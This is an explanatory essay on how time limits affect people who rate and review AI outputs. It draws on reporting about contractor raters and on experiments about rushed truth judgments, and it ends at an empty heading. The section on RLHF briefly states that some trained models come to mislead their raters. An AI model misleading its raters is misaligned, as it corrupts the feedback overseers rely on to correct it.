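# Time pressure and deliberation in human review of AI outputs

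## Who reviews AI outputs, and how much time do they get?

People who review AI outputs score answers, choose the better of two, look for errors, or decide whether to act on an output. Most of the systems they review are language models, which generate text in reply to a request and power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Companies need reviewers because no automatic test covers everything they want from a model, including good sense and a suitable tone. Much of this work has a time limit. Psychologists have found that people are often worse at telling true statements from false ones when they have to decide quickly, or when they skip deliberation, the further effortful thinking that can follow a first answer. If the same is true of reviewers, a tight time limit could introduce errors into a model's training or allow a faulty output to be used.

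Here, a reviewer is anyone who judges an AI output. A rater is a reviewer whom a company pays to score or compare outputs.

### Training, testing and approval

Much human review of AI outputs is used to train models. The rater sees a request with one or two of the model's answers, and scores them or picks the better one. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) describes a worker at the contracting firm Appen who compared two answers about Florida's ban on gender-affirming care, rating them for helpfulness and relevance. (Bard was Gemini's predecessor.) A rater who wrote about the job in The Spinoff in 2025 had to score accuracy, instruction following, writing style and safety. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that hundreds of contractors on one OpenAI project read real ChatGPT conversations and criticise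 the replies, partly for sycophancy, the habit of flattering the user. A single rating may therefore combine several judgments, only one of which is whether the answer is true.

Other reviewers test a model before its release, and often afterwards too. They compare its answers with reference answers, or "red-team" it by writing requests meant to provoke false, biased or dangerous answers. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study of US data workers by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, a former worker for Outlier, a platform that hires raters, described one such project. Workers had two hours for each task, and earned nothing if they had not got the AI to "break" by then. Mistakes in testing affect the model only indirectly, by distorting what its developers know about it and therefore what they fix and release.

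Once an AI system is in use, programmers, doctors and other people who are not raters often approve its outputs, for example by letting an agent run a command or accepting a suggested diagnosis. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture who works on Google projects, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that her team has to fix an AI tool's errors before the text reaches the client, and that answering complaints about quality seems to take up a quarter of the writers' day. A wrong approval in use immediately affects one document or action. A single wrong rating in training has hardly any effect, but if many raters err in the same direction, the mistake can affect everyone who uses the model.

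In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), ratings affect a model's behaviour through a second model, called a reward model. Engineers collect a large number of judgements, commonly choices between two answers to the same request, and train the reward model to predict them by giving each answer a score. Under a standard formula, if answer A scores *d* points more than answer B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−*d*), or about 73 per cent for a one-point lead. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' choices. The original model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them in place of the raters, and a learning algorithm makes the original model more likely to produce high-scoring kinds of answer, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The trained model writes more of what raters tended to favour,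 whether or not they were right to favour it, and some models come to mislead their raters in the process.

### What raters report about their time

Nobody outside the companies knows how many raters there are. Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, counted about 1,400 at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that works for Google, and quoted a union organiser's estimate of up to 12,000 across all of Google's contractors. Cox obtained an internal document that mentions OpenAI projects with more than ten thousand raters. Pay varies widely. The 160 workers who answered AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey reported a median of $15 an hour, while Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) gives rates of $150 or more for the lawyers, bankers and programmers whom platforms such as Mercor and Surge recruit.

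Highly qualified reviewers can still be given tasks outside their expertise. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* relays The Guardian's finding that raters without special expertise had to verify answers about astrophysics and medicine. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google encouraged raters until late 2024 to skip material they lacked the expertise to judge, then changed the policy and encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. A layperson presumably needs more time for such tasks than a specialist would.

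For Bard, the documents that Alba saw set some deadlines for auditing an answer as low as three minutes. The guidelines required little more than raters could do in that time. Raters were to look for misleading content using their "current knowledge or quick web search", and they did not have to do a rigorous fact check when judging helpfulness. One sample answer about who Michael Jackson is dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, and the guidelines classed the error as minor. So the raters' instructions told them to tolerate some of the false statements they let pass in those months, and more time would not have changed that.

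The Guardian reported in September 2025 that one GlobalLogic rater's timer had been cut from 30 minutes to 15 for responses of about 500 words. The same month, WIRED described five-minute timers in its report on the layoff of more than 200 of Google's contract raters (summarised in Goreja, 2025).

Five minutes also comes up repeatedly in the interviews that AWU-CWA and TechEquity conducted between April and July 2025. A worker on Google projects said that she checks facts all day with five minutes for each task, under close monitoring. The former Outlier worker recalled projects with an average turnaround of five minutes in which the text to read, grade and comment on was as long as an essay. Other Outlier projects allowed an hour, after which the task expired and the worker lost the pay for it. A worker at Telus, another contractor, had five minutes to clear YouTube videos that could last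 three hours, and understood that anyone who took ten minutes would get paid for five. (That last job is content moderation, not the review of AI outputs, but the pay rule is the point.)

In the survey, 69 per cent of respondents had to meet "average estimated times", the industry's term for the expected minutes per task, and more than half of them said the times were often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60 per cent at least occasionally skipped a task or escalated it to someone else for that reason, and 33 per cent did so frequently every week. If raters skip the long and difficult items, the ratings that reach the engineers come disproportionately from easy ones, and the accuracy of the remaining ratings won't reveal this. The sample is small, though, and far from random. The organisers tried out the questionnaire on union members, then spread it through social media and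 workers' own networks, where people with a grievance are more likely to respond.

Conditions also differ from project to project. Nieman Lab interviewed an Outlier rater who does most of her work in 30-minute blocks, scoring real chat histories against a rubric. The reports from 2026 focus more on time pressure than on how many minutes reviewers get. Brad Salomons, a former government employee who took up AI training work, wrote in *digital boss* in November that his tasks had timers. His employer's software calculated his performance from the time he spent and reassigned the task when he ran over. He considers himself a quick worker but still had to rush, and he calls time limits on work that needs accuracy a "crazy reverse incentive" (Salomons, 2026). According to Josh Dzieza's feature on expert trainers for The Verge, excerpted by Longreads, earning decent money depends on working fast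 and meeting each platform's productivity metrics.

All of this evidence comes from workers, or from documents that workers gave to journalists. It shows that time limits of a few minutes exist, but not what the typical limit is or what share of ratings people make under a limit. To find that out, we would want the laboratories' own records of minutes per task and the length of what the rater had to read.

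In 2023 Google disputed that an automated system flagged workers for exceeding time targets, and said that Appen handled performance reviews. It suggested that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead. Its main argument was that the ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models" and are far from its only way of promoting accuracy. Two years later a spokesperson similarly told The Guardian, in a statement that Tangermann quoted, that the ratings help measure how well Google's systems work but do not directly affect its algorithms or models.

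The raters cannot rebut this claim, since by their own account they do not know where their feedback goes. But the claim depends heavily on the word "directly", because in RLHF ratings change a model only through a reward model. In the same 2023 statement, Google said that it collects ratings on a sliding scale "to get more precise feedback to improve these models". Even if the ratings are used only for testing, hasty ones give a company a wrong idea of how good its product is. Raters may also influence models by another indirect route. According to Slashdot's summary of WIRED's reporting, internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using human raters to train a system that would rate responses automatically.

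### Limits, felt pressure and chosen speed

In these accounts, "rushed" covers several different situations, and research on the subject also mixes them. A time limit is a rule, such as a task expiring after an hour or pay stopping after five minutes. It creates time pressure only if it makes people decide sooner than they otherwise would, so a one-hour limit on a ten-minute task creates none.

Felt time pressure is the experience of being rushed. It can be much stronger than a task's formal time limit would suggest, and people may hurry even when no task expires. One worker, who called the estimated times "the almighty driver", told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that during layoffs workers could not tell whether they were average or ahead, and that many overworked until they burned out. A colleague recalled the head of a rating project telling staff to get their times down or lose their jobs.

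Chosen speed is the pace a person works at when no rule sets it, and it can be linked to quality for reasons unrelated to time limits. Cox found that supervisors on OpenAI's projects treat very fast work as one sign that a contractor has secretly used AI. A rater also told him they had paid no attention and chosen at random, or deliberately picked the worst answer. In such a group, fast raters might well be less accurate than slow ones, but it would be wrong to conclude that a longer time limit would help them. The comparison can also mislead in the other direction, because an expert may be both fast and accurate.

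To learn what a time limit does, researchers have to assign it at random, so that the hurried and unhurried groups contain a similar mix of people. Even then, the hurried group has both less time and more stress, and unless the researchers also vary or measure stress, they cannot tell which of the two worsened performance.

### Discrimination and response bias

A reviewer under pressure can go wrong in two ways that look alike from outside. She can have poor discrimination, which is the ability to tell correct items from incorrect ones, or a response bias, which is a general lean towards saying "correct" or "incorrect" whatever the item. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 correct answers and 100 wrong ones. Unhurried, she approves 85 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones, so her false positive rate, the share of wrong answers she accepts, is 20 per cent.

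The usual measure of discrimination is d′ ("d-prime"). It assumes that each answer gives the reviewer some impression of correctness, that the impressions from correct and wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and that she approves any answer whose impression falls above a cut-off. d′ is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations. To estimate it, one converts each approval rate into a position on the standard bell curve, written *z*, and subtracts the value for wrong answers from the value for correct ones: *z*(0.85) − *z*(0.20) = 1.04 − (−0.84), or about 1.9. A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of zero. Response bias depends on where the cut-off sits, and moving the cut-off does not change d′.

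| Reviewer | Correct answers approved (of 100) | Wrong answers approved (of 100) | d′ | Right verdicts (of 200) | Wrong answers as a share of all approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 85 | 20 | 1.9 | 165 | 19% |
| Discriminates worse | 75 | 30 | 1.2 | 145 | 29% |
| Only more lenient | 94 | 37 | 1.9 | 157 | 28% |

The lenient reviewer accepts more wrong answers than the one who discriminates worse, but only because she has lowered her bar. She can still tell right answers from wrong ones as well as before. Stricter instructions, or a penalty for bad approvals, might return her bar to its earlier level. They would not be enough for the reviewer with a d′ of 1.2, because raising his bar would also make him reject more correct answers. He needs more evidence, which may mean more time or more knowledge.

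Which of the two faults does more harm depends on the kind of review. When someone approves outputs one at a time, both do harm, and in this example they leave almost the same share of wrong answers among those approved. When a rater picks the better of two answers, leniency largely cancels out because it raises the rater's opinion of both. Under the same bell-curve model, the unhurried reviewer and the lenient one would each choose a correct answer over a wrong one about 91 times in 100, and the reviewer who discriminates worse would do so about 80 times. If rushing makes raters more lenient in general, that would do little damage to the comparisons used to train a reward model, but if it makes them worse at discriminating, more of those comparisons would be wrong. To distinguish the two faults, researchers need to know how often hurried people approved correct answers as well as how often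 they accepted wrong ones.

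## Do people judge true and false claims worse when rushed?

People usually judge true and false claims worse when rushed, though in most experiments so far the effect is small. Much of the research uses news headlines, which people can read and judge within seconds. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) showed 760 American adults 32 headlines each, half of them true, laid out like Facebook posts, and asked whether each one was accurate. One group had no time limit. The other saw a six-second countdown for each headline and lost that headline's five-pence bonus if they ran over. People in a pilot without a limit had taken a median of 6.9 seconds, so the time pressure was mild.

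The unhurried group judged 72.7 per cent of the headlines correctly, and the hurried group 69.6 per cent. The ability to tell true headlines from false ones, on a scale equivalent to d′, was 1.44 in the unhurried group and 1.17 in the hurried group. Both groups leaned towards calling headlines false, the hurried group by 0.05 less, a difference that could easily be chance (95 per cent interval −0.02 to 0.13). Time pressure therefore made people less accurate on both true and false headlines, without making them noticeably more inclined to call headlines true.

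One headline in 32 sounds trivial, but a loss of that size could matter to raters who compare answers. Under the bell-curve model behind d′, someone with a d′ of 1.44 who sees a true headline beside a false one will pick the true one about 85 times in 100. With a d′ of 1.17, the figure is about 80. The number of wrong choices would rise by a third. (Nobody in the experiment compared pairs, so this is only a calculation.)

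Time pressure worsened people's judgments by about the same amount whether they scored high or low on the cognitive reflection test (CRT), a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers.

### A fast answer, then a free one

Psychologists use the two-response method to test whether hurried people would correct their own mistakes if they kept thinking, which a comparison between two groups can't show. Each person judges the same item twice. Participants first memorise a pattern, such as five dots in a four-by-four grid, which occupies some of the working memory they would otherwise use for thinking. They then see a headline and have to judge it before a deadline while still remembering the pattern. Afterwards they see the same headline again, with no deadline and nothing to memorise, and give a final answer. The change between the two answers is an estimate of what deliberation adds.

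In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) set the deadline at seven seconds, the average time people in a pre-test took to read a headline. About 600 people answered twice, and about 400 others answered once without a time limit. Each person judged 16 political headlines, half of them true. Half of the true headlines and half of the false ones favoured the Republicans, and the rest favoured the Democrats.

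The experiment was meant to decide between two accounts of what deliberation is for. On one account, called "Motivated System 2 Reasoning" (System 2 is a common label for slow, effortful thinking), people deliberate to defend their political identity. A Democrat who thinks for longer should then find more reasons to believe headlines that favour Democrats and to dismiss those that favour Republicans, whether or not they are true. On the classical account, deliberation mostly corrects hasty mistakes, so it should reduce belief in false headlines whichever party they favour.

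The results supported the classical account. People believed fewer false headlines in their final answers than in their first ones, and about as many true ones. The odds of accepting a true headline, relative to the odds of accepting a false one, rose by a factor of about 1.4. People favoured headlines that suited their own side, but further thought barely changed this preference. If the motivated account had been right, giving raters more time with political material might have made their ratings more partisan.

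Bago and colleagues' results on response bias, though, do not quite match those of Sultan and colleagues. Bago and colleagues' participants accepted more false headlines under pressure and no fewer true ones, so they became more lenient as well as worse at discriminating. The memory task may explain the difference, or people may grow more suspicious of a headline when asked about it a second time. Comparing the hurried first answers with those of people who answered only once avoids the second problem. In that comparison, hurried people accepted more false headlines of both slants but also rejected more of the true headlines that went against their politics, so it is still unclear whether haste makes people more lenient.

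A rushed first answer can also affect a later one. In an earlier test with 623 people and politically neutral headlines, people's second answers were better than their rushed first ones, but still worse than those of people who were never rushed. The same happened in the main experiment with headlines that went against a person's politics. A reviewer who makes a rushed judgment may therefore not fully correct it when given more time.

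### Vanishing text and generous deadlines

In both experiments, people judged old headlines in a single sitting. Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026), in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, instead tested people during their daily lives. In spring 2024, 110 students at the University of Konstanz received three notifications a day for two weeks. Each led to a news item of up to three sentences that the BBC or the German news service Tagesschau had just published. The student saw, at random, the original, a paraphrase by OpenAI's GPT-4, or a version to which GPT-4 had added misinformation. The text sometimes disappeared after seven seconds and otherwise stayed on the screen, but students always had unlimited time to judge it.

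On a five-point scale, the students rated false items 1.09 points less accurate than true ones when the text stayed visible, and 0.82 points less accurate when it disappeared. The gap shrank by a quarter, mostly because ratings of false items rose by 0.22 points. Ratings of true items did not change significantly. Shevchenko and Reips (2025), in *Samply Stream API*, describe the study as a conceptual replication of the experiment by Bago and colleagues, and the pattern is similar. The students found only 1.2 per cent of items unreadable, and the altered items were no less readable than the originals, so garbled prose did not reveal which items were false.

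However, some of the effect may come from forgetting, because students had to answer from memory when the text vanished but could otherwise reread it while answering the question. Forgetting is less of a problem for reviewers who can keep the output on the screen.

A deadline may change people's answers even if most of them finish well before it. Protzko, Zedelius and Schooler (2019), in *Rushing to Appear Virtuous*, asked 1,500 Americans to answer "true" or "false" to ten statements about themselves, such as "I have never intensely disliked anyone." The study randomly assigned people to answer each statement either within 11 seconds or only after 11 seconds. The hurried group took 4.8 seconds on average. They gave an average of 5.1 flattering answers out of ten, compared with 4.7 in the slow group, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. In a second sample of 1,500, the difference was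 0.11 standard deviations. People in a separate sample, given no time instructions, scored much like the slow group, which suggests that the difference came from hurrying rather than waiting.

The researchers also checked whether the hurried group had been clicking at random. Random clicking would have made a person's answer to one statement a worse guide to their other answers, but hurrying did not have that effect. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Under Time Pressure, People Tell Us What We Want to Hear*, Protzko said that a lot of research based on quick answers may need to be re-examined, because psychologists had assumed that such answers reveal what people really think.

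Nobody checked whether these self-descriptions were true, so the experiments don't measure how well people tell true claims from false ones. They are more relevant to ratings of tone, helpfulness or safety, where a rushed rater might give the score she thinks her employer wants, though this is a guess based on a small effect in a different task.

### Haste without harm, and checking that misleads

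The strongest evidence on the other side comes from three experiments at the University of Mannheim, with a total of 317 participants. The researchers studied the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe a statement more after encountering it before. They expected time pressure to strengthen the effect because familiarity is immediate, while knowledge takes effort to retrieve, so people in a hurry should rely more on familiarity.

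Participants first read or heard a set of trivia statements and sorted them, for example by topic. Later they judged a mixture of old and new statements as true or false. Once a statement had finished playing or had been on the screen for three seconds, the hurried groups had 0.65 seconds to answer in the first experiment, one second in the second, and a personal limit that averaged 0.78 seconds in the third. Repetition raised the share of statements that people called true by 5 to 11 percentage points, but the increase was no larger under time pressure. The pooled data were about 16 times more likely if time pressure does not change the effect of repetition than if it strengthens it. Consistent with this, Sultan and colleagues found that people were much more likely to call a headline true if it seemed familiar, and that time pressure slightly weakened this tendency. A rater who has seen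 the same false claim in many model answers may come to believe it whether or not they are rushed.

In the second and third Mannheim experiments, hurried participants told true statements from false ones as well as unhurried participants did. In the second, the hurried participants called more statements true overall, 56 per cent against 52. Their response bias changed without a loss of discrimination, the reverse of what happened with the headlines.

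Such short deadlines did not make judgments worse, perhaps because the clock started only after participants had read or heard the statement, when they may have already made up their minds. Deliberation also had little chance to improve answers in those two experiments. Half the statements were so easy that most people knew the answer at once, and the rest were so obscure that participants did no better than guessing even without a time limit. Headlines probably fall somewhere in between, since a few seconds' thought can be enough to notice that a story is implausible.

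More time can even make judgments worse, depending on how people spend it. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which people judged recent news articles that professional fact-checkers had also judged, with or without encouragement to search online first. In the first experiment, encouraging people to search made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false article as true, a relative increase of about a fifth. In the second, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false or misleading, 17.6 per cent switched to "true". Only 5.8 per cent of those who had wrongly believed it switched the other way.

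Searching often made people believe true articles more, too. In the fifth experiment, belief rose by 10.7 points for false articles and 15 points for true ones. This looks more like a change in response bias than a loss of discrimination, with people becoming more willing to believe whatever they had looked up. A browser extension recorded the Google results that participants saw in this experiment. Belief in false articles rose among those whose results included a good share of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. Participants' search terms affected their results, so this comparison does not prove that bad results caused the false beliefs, though they plausibly could have. When people pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77 per cent of the searches returned at least one unreliable site, against 21 per cent of other searches.

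Aslett and colleagues varied whether people searched and set no deadlines, so their results do not contradict the finding that rushing does harm. The results suggest that extra time for checking helps little if the available evidence is poor. A rater who pastes a model's claim into a search engine could well find the kind of page the model learned the error from. Searching does not always make judgments worse, though. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, a study of misleading videos, 104 people gave the content an average credibility score of 2.2 after watching and 1.9 after searching online.

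### Late answers

Every deadline produces some late answers, and how researchers score them can hide an effect or create one. For example, a reviewer who judges 70 easy outputs with 90 per cent accuracy and 30 hard ones with 60 per cent accuracy gets 81 out of 100 right. Under a deadline, she runs out of time on 20 of the hard ones. If the researchers drop those 20, she gets 69 out of 80 right, or 86 per cent, and seems to have improved although she judges no output any better than before. If they count the 20 as mistakes, her accuracy falls to 69 per cent, and the whole drop comes from slowness.

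Excluding participants entirely creates a different problem. People who meet a deadline may differ from those who miss it, so the remaining group is in effect self-selected, as *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects* points out. A dispute over generosity shows how much this can matter. In 2012 Rand, Greene and Nowak reported that people gave more money to a common project when they had to decide quickly. For the *Registered Replication Report* (2017), researchers repeated the experiment 21 times, and 65.9 per cent of people in the hurried condition missed the time limit. Among those who followed their instructions, the hurried group gave 10.4 percentage points more than the group that had to wait. When everyone was included, the hurried group gave 0.4 points less.

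Generous people may decide faster. If so, removing people who missed the deadline would make the hurried group look more generous even if the deadline had changed nobody's mind. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Project Examines Cooperation Under Time Pressure*, Rand replied that the results fit both a real effect and a selection bias. Researchers can avoid this bias with intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps everyone in their randomly assigned group, but a real effect will then look smaller if many people ignore the time limit. Protzko and colleagues kept everyone, although only 43 per cent of their slow group complied with the timing, compared with 97 per cent of the hurried group.

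The headline experiments stand up well to this criticism. Sultan and colleagues dropped answers that took over six seconds in the hurried group and over a minute in the unhurried group, about 2 per cent of the answers in each. Even if every answer dropped from the hurried group had been right and every one dropped from the unhurried group had been wrong, the hurried group would still have been less accurate by more than one percentage point.

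Bago and colleagues lost 4.1 per cent of the first answers because participants missed the deadline. They had also planned to exclude trials in which people got the dot pattern wrong, but found that people with higher CRT scores did better on the dots, so excluding those trials would have skewed the first answers towards more reflective people. They kept the trials, and the results were much the same either way. In the Mannheim experiments, hurried participants missed the deadline in 5.6 to 9.8 per cent of trials, and the researchers excluded those trials. If people ran out of time mainly on statements they were unsure of, the exclusions would make the hurried groups look better at telling true statements from false ones than they were. This possibility makes the finding that time pressure did no harm a little less convincing.

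### From headlines to AI outputs

The most obvious difference between these tasks and reviewing AI outputs is the amount of reading. Six seconds is enough to read a headline, so the time pressure mostly reduces thinking. A hurried reviewer with several hundred words to read may skim or stop halfway, and even good judgement won't help her catch an error she hasn't read. But a limit of several minutes may be ample for a short answer. The headline experiments don't show what limit on a longer review would create the same pressure. Six seconds was only 13 per cent below the median time in the pilot, while the GlobalLogic rater who spoke to The Guardian saw a timer cut by half. If the proportion of time lost matters most, the headline results may understate how much time pressure harms raters' work. However, the old timer may have been longer than the job required.

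Participants in the timed experiments also couldn't check claims during the task. They could rely only on their own knowledge, how plausible the story seemed and, for Sultan and colleagues' headlines, the name of the source. They had little left to discover after a few more seconds of thought, which limited how much extra time could help. A reviewer who can run a program, redo a calculation or open a cited document might find something decisive in ten extra minutes, so a deadline that prevents such checks could reduce accuracy by far more than three percentage points.

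The errors also differ. A false headline is usually false as a whole, so a reader can reject it because the story sounds wrong. An AI answer may be correct except for one date, like the Bard guidelines' sample answer that gave the wrong year for the film *Moonwalker*, and a general sense of plausibility won't help a reviewer find such a mistake. The GPT-4 items that Shevchenko and colleagues used are closer to this, because the model rewrote real news stories at about their original length. But the students were still judging news, and they knew it might be misinformation.

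The finding about response bias is probably the least safe to apply to AI review. Half of the items in the headline experiments were false, and Sultan and colleagues warn that people might lean differently when false items are much rarer, as they are in ordinary news. A reviewer whose last fifty outputs were all fine has good reason to expect the next one to be fine. If a deadline leaves her little time to look, she may approve it on that expectation, a kind of leniency that none of these experiments would have detected.

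## Are more reflective people better judges of truth?

Many studies have found that people who score higher on the cognitive reflection test (CRT) are, on average, better at telling true news headlines from false ones. But the test also measures ability, and some people see the right answers to its puzzles at once, so low scorers wouldn't necessarily catch up by thinking for longer.

*Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three puzzles. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the answer that first comes to mind is 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. In another puzzle, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48. It covers half the lake on day 47, though many people say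 day 24.

### What a score measures

Frederick described cognitive reflection as the ability or disposition to resist giving the first answer that comes to mind. He had good evidence that the wrong answers are tempting. Nearly everyone who missed the bat-and-ball puzzle said 10 cents, and some who solved it had written 10 cents and crossed it out. People did much better on a similar puzzle that has harder arithmetic but no tempting wrong answer, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and differ in price by 13 cents.

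Those who fell for the puzzle also thought it was easy, guessing that 92 per cent of people would solve it, while those who answered correctly guessed 62 per cent. If raters are similar, letting them decide when to take extra time may not help much, because those who most need to check their answers will see no reason to.

But "ability or disposition" covers two different things. Someone may say 10 cents because she didn't check or because she can't do the algebra. Among the 3,428 people who took Frederick's test, most of them American students, a third solved none of the puzzles and 17 per cent solved all three. Scores correlated 0.46 with results on the mathematics part of the SAT, a college entrance exam, and 0.43 with a test of general ability that employers use, but only 0.22 with a questionnaire about how much people enjoy thinking. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a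 perfect one.) So a high score is better evidence that someone is able than that she likes to think things over, although people may not describe their own habits accurately.

Later researchers have tried to reduce the role of mathematics by adding puzzles without numbers to work out. One asks what place you are in if you overtake the runner in second place. (Second, not first.)

### Scores and headlines

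In *Lazy, not biased* (2019), Pennycook and Rand found that people with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) believed fewer false political headlines, whichever party the headlines favoured, and were better at telling false headlines from true ones. They argue that people fall for false news mainly because they don't think enough about it.

Completely invented stories are often implausible, though, which makes them an easy test. *Beyond "fake news"* (Ross, Rand and Pennycook, 2021) added "hyperpartisan" headlines, which describe real events in a misleading way. In one, Donald Trump had said "stupid things" on Fox News, with no mention of what they were. About half of the study's 1,973 American participants judged whether 30 headlines described real events accurately and without bias. The others said whether they would share them. Everyone then took a seven-question CRT that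 included four non-numerical puzzles.

The correlation between CRT scores and the ability to tell true headlines from false ones ranged from 0.15 to 0.42, depending on the participants' politics, the slant of the headlines and where the researchers recruited participants. For telling true headlines from hyperpartisan ones, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.38. The hyperpartisan result is probably more relevant to AI outputs, which are often only partly wrong. Even a correlation of 0.42 leaves more than four-fifths of the variation in this ability between people unexplained.

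*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) provides the largest body of data. This meta-analysis pooled 256,337 judgments by 11,561 people in 31 American experiments. On average, people judged 68 per cent of headlines correctly. In the main analysis, CRT scores were more strongly linked to telling true headlines from false ones than any other personal characteristic was, with a coefficient of 0.66. The coefficient for age was 0.38, with older people doing better. The coefficient for education was 0.07, too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Because the analysis held CRT scores constant, educated people may still judge better if they are more reflective, but a degree seemed to add little beyond that.

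Reflective people were also somewhat more inclined to call any headline false. A company that tested applicants only on how many wrong answers they caught would therefore slightly overrate the reflective ones.

### Reasoning in defence of a group

Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, takes a less favourable view of reasoning. In his "Motivated System 2 Reasoning" account, people deliberate to defend their political identity. One citizen's mistaken view of climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but she may lose her friends' respect if she disagrees with them about it. It can therefore make sense for her to put effort into finding reasons to agree with them. If Kahan is right, the best reasoners should be the most partisan.

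Ross and colleagues found no sign that people with high CRT scores believed more of the false or hyperpartisan headlines that suited their own side. One result does fit Kahan's account. Among people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk who preferred Trump to Hillary Clinton, those with higher scores were more likely to accept true headlines that favoured Republicans, but less likely to accept true ones that favoured Democrats. These higher scorers were even more sceptical of false pro-Democrat headlines, so overall they still told true from false better than lower scorers did.

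The meta-analysis by Sultan and colleagues also gives Kahan some support. People were generally more likely to believe headlines that suited their politics, and this tendency was slightly stronger among those with high CRT scores. The researchers urge caution because the effect was small and some large studies with representative samples have not found it. The effect also did not appear when Batailler and colleagues reanalysed Pennycook and Rand's data, as Sultan and colleagues noted in their earlier paper on time pressure. In the meta-analysis, high scorers were better than low scorers at telling true headlines from false ones, by about the same amount whichever side a headline favoured, so reflection may make people slightly more partisan without making them worse judges of truth.

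A different objection is that discrimination is the wrong thing to worry about. Gawronski, Ng and Luke, in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, argue that people believe false headlines mainly because they demand less evidence for claims that suit their politics. They measure how much evidence someone demands with the cut-off *c* = −½[*z*(share of true headlines accepted) + *z*(share of false headlines accepted)]. A higher *c* means that a person is harder to convince. Here is how an imaginary partisan might respond:

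| Headlines | True ones accepted | False ones accepted | d′ | Cut-off *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour her party | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Favour the other party | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | +0.42 |

Pennycook and Rand reason that a partisan bias should make a person worse at telling true headlines from false ones when the headlines suit her side. By that measure this woman has no bias, because her discrimination (d′) is the same in both rows. Gawronski and colleagues compare the cut-offs instead, and by their measure she is strongly biased. She believes half of the false headlines that favour her party and only a fifth of those that favour the other. Much of the dispute is about how to define bias, and both sides can be right about what they measured.

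In four experiments with 2,423 people, Gawronski and colleagues used each person's responses to half of the headlines to predict which false ones they would believe in the other half. Partisan bias predicted belief strongly and consistently, while discrimination between true and false headlines predicted it much more weakly and sometimes not at all. According to *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, Nahon and colleagues found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19 vaccines.

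There are two reasons not to make too much of this ranking. First, partisan bias makes people believe more false claims from their own side but fewer from the other, so its effects partly cancel out in a balanced set of headlines, while poor discrimination leads to errors on both sides. Second, the ranking was less clear in a later study from Gawronski's own group, *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 274 people judged 80 political headlines, and the analysis used discrimination, partisan bias and general leniency together as predictors. For false headlines that suited people's politics, general leniency was the strongest predictor in both halves of the data. Discrimination was a stronger predictor than partisan bias in one half and a weaker one in the other.

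Partisan bias matters mainly when raters judge political topics, since a mistake in a calculation or a film's release date seldom helps a party. On political topics, it can do more damage than ordinary leniency, which largely cancels out when a rater compares two answers. Suppose the woman in the table compares a true answer that favours the other party with a false one that favours hers. If her bias makes answers that favour her party seem more likely to be true, she will choose the true one only half the time, compared with about 72 per cent of the time when both answers favour the same party.

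Choosing raters with high CRT scores would probably not solve this problem. In the study by Hubeny and colleagues, CRT scores correlated at 0.30 with discrimination, but at only 0.11 with partisan bias, which could easily be chance, and hardly at all with general leniency. More time might not solve it either. In one of the experiments by Gawronski and colleagues, half of the participants gave their first reaction within seven seconds, and the rest could think carefully for as long as they liked. The unhurried group told true from false slightly better but was about as partisan.

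Bago, Rand and Pennycook showed false headlines with dubious sources and true ones with well-known sources, so their participants may have used the extra time only to think about the source. Gawronski and colleagues showed no sources in their experiment, and extra time still helped.

### Right answers that come quickly

In *The Smart System 1* (2019), Bago and De Neys tested the bat-and-ball puzzle with the two-response method, asking people for a rushed answer and then one without time pressure. Many of those who ended with the correct answer, 5 cents, had already given it the first time. This conflicts with the usual explanation that everyone first thinks of 10 cents and careful people then correct it.

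People do sometimes correct a wrong first answer, as the crossed-out answers on Frederick's forms show. But a correct final answer is not evidence that someone did this, because some people may have done enough similar sums for the right answer to come automatically, and others may remember the puzzle. A high CRT score can therefore reflect good first impressions as well as a habit of questioning them.

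In Sultan and colleagues' experiment on time pressure, a six-second limit harmed high and low scorers' judgments of headlines about equally. If reflective people judged better only because they thought for longer, the limit should have removed part of their advantage, so this result also suggests that their advantage has another source. A stricter limit might give a different result.

Extra time, then, mainly helps people who start with a wrong answer and can find the mistake. It does little for people who were right immediately or who lack the knowledge to do better.

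### Making people wait

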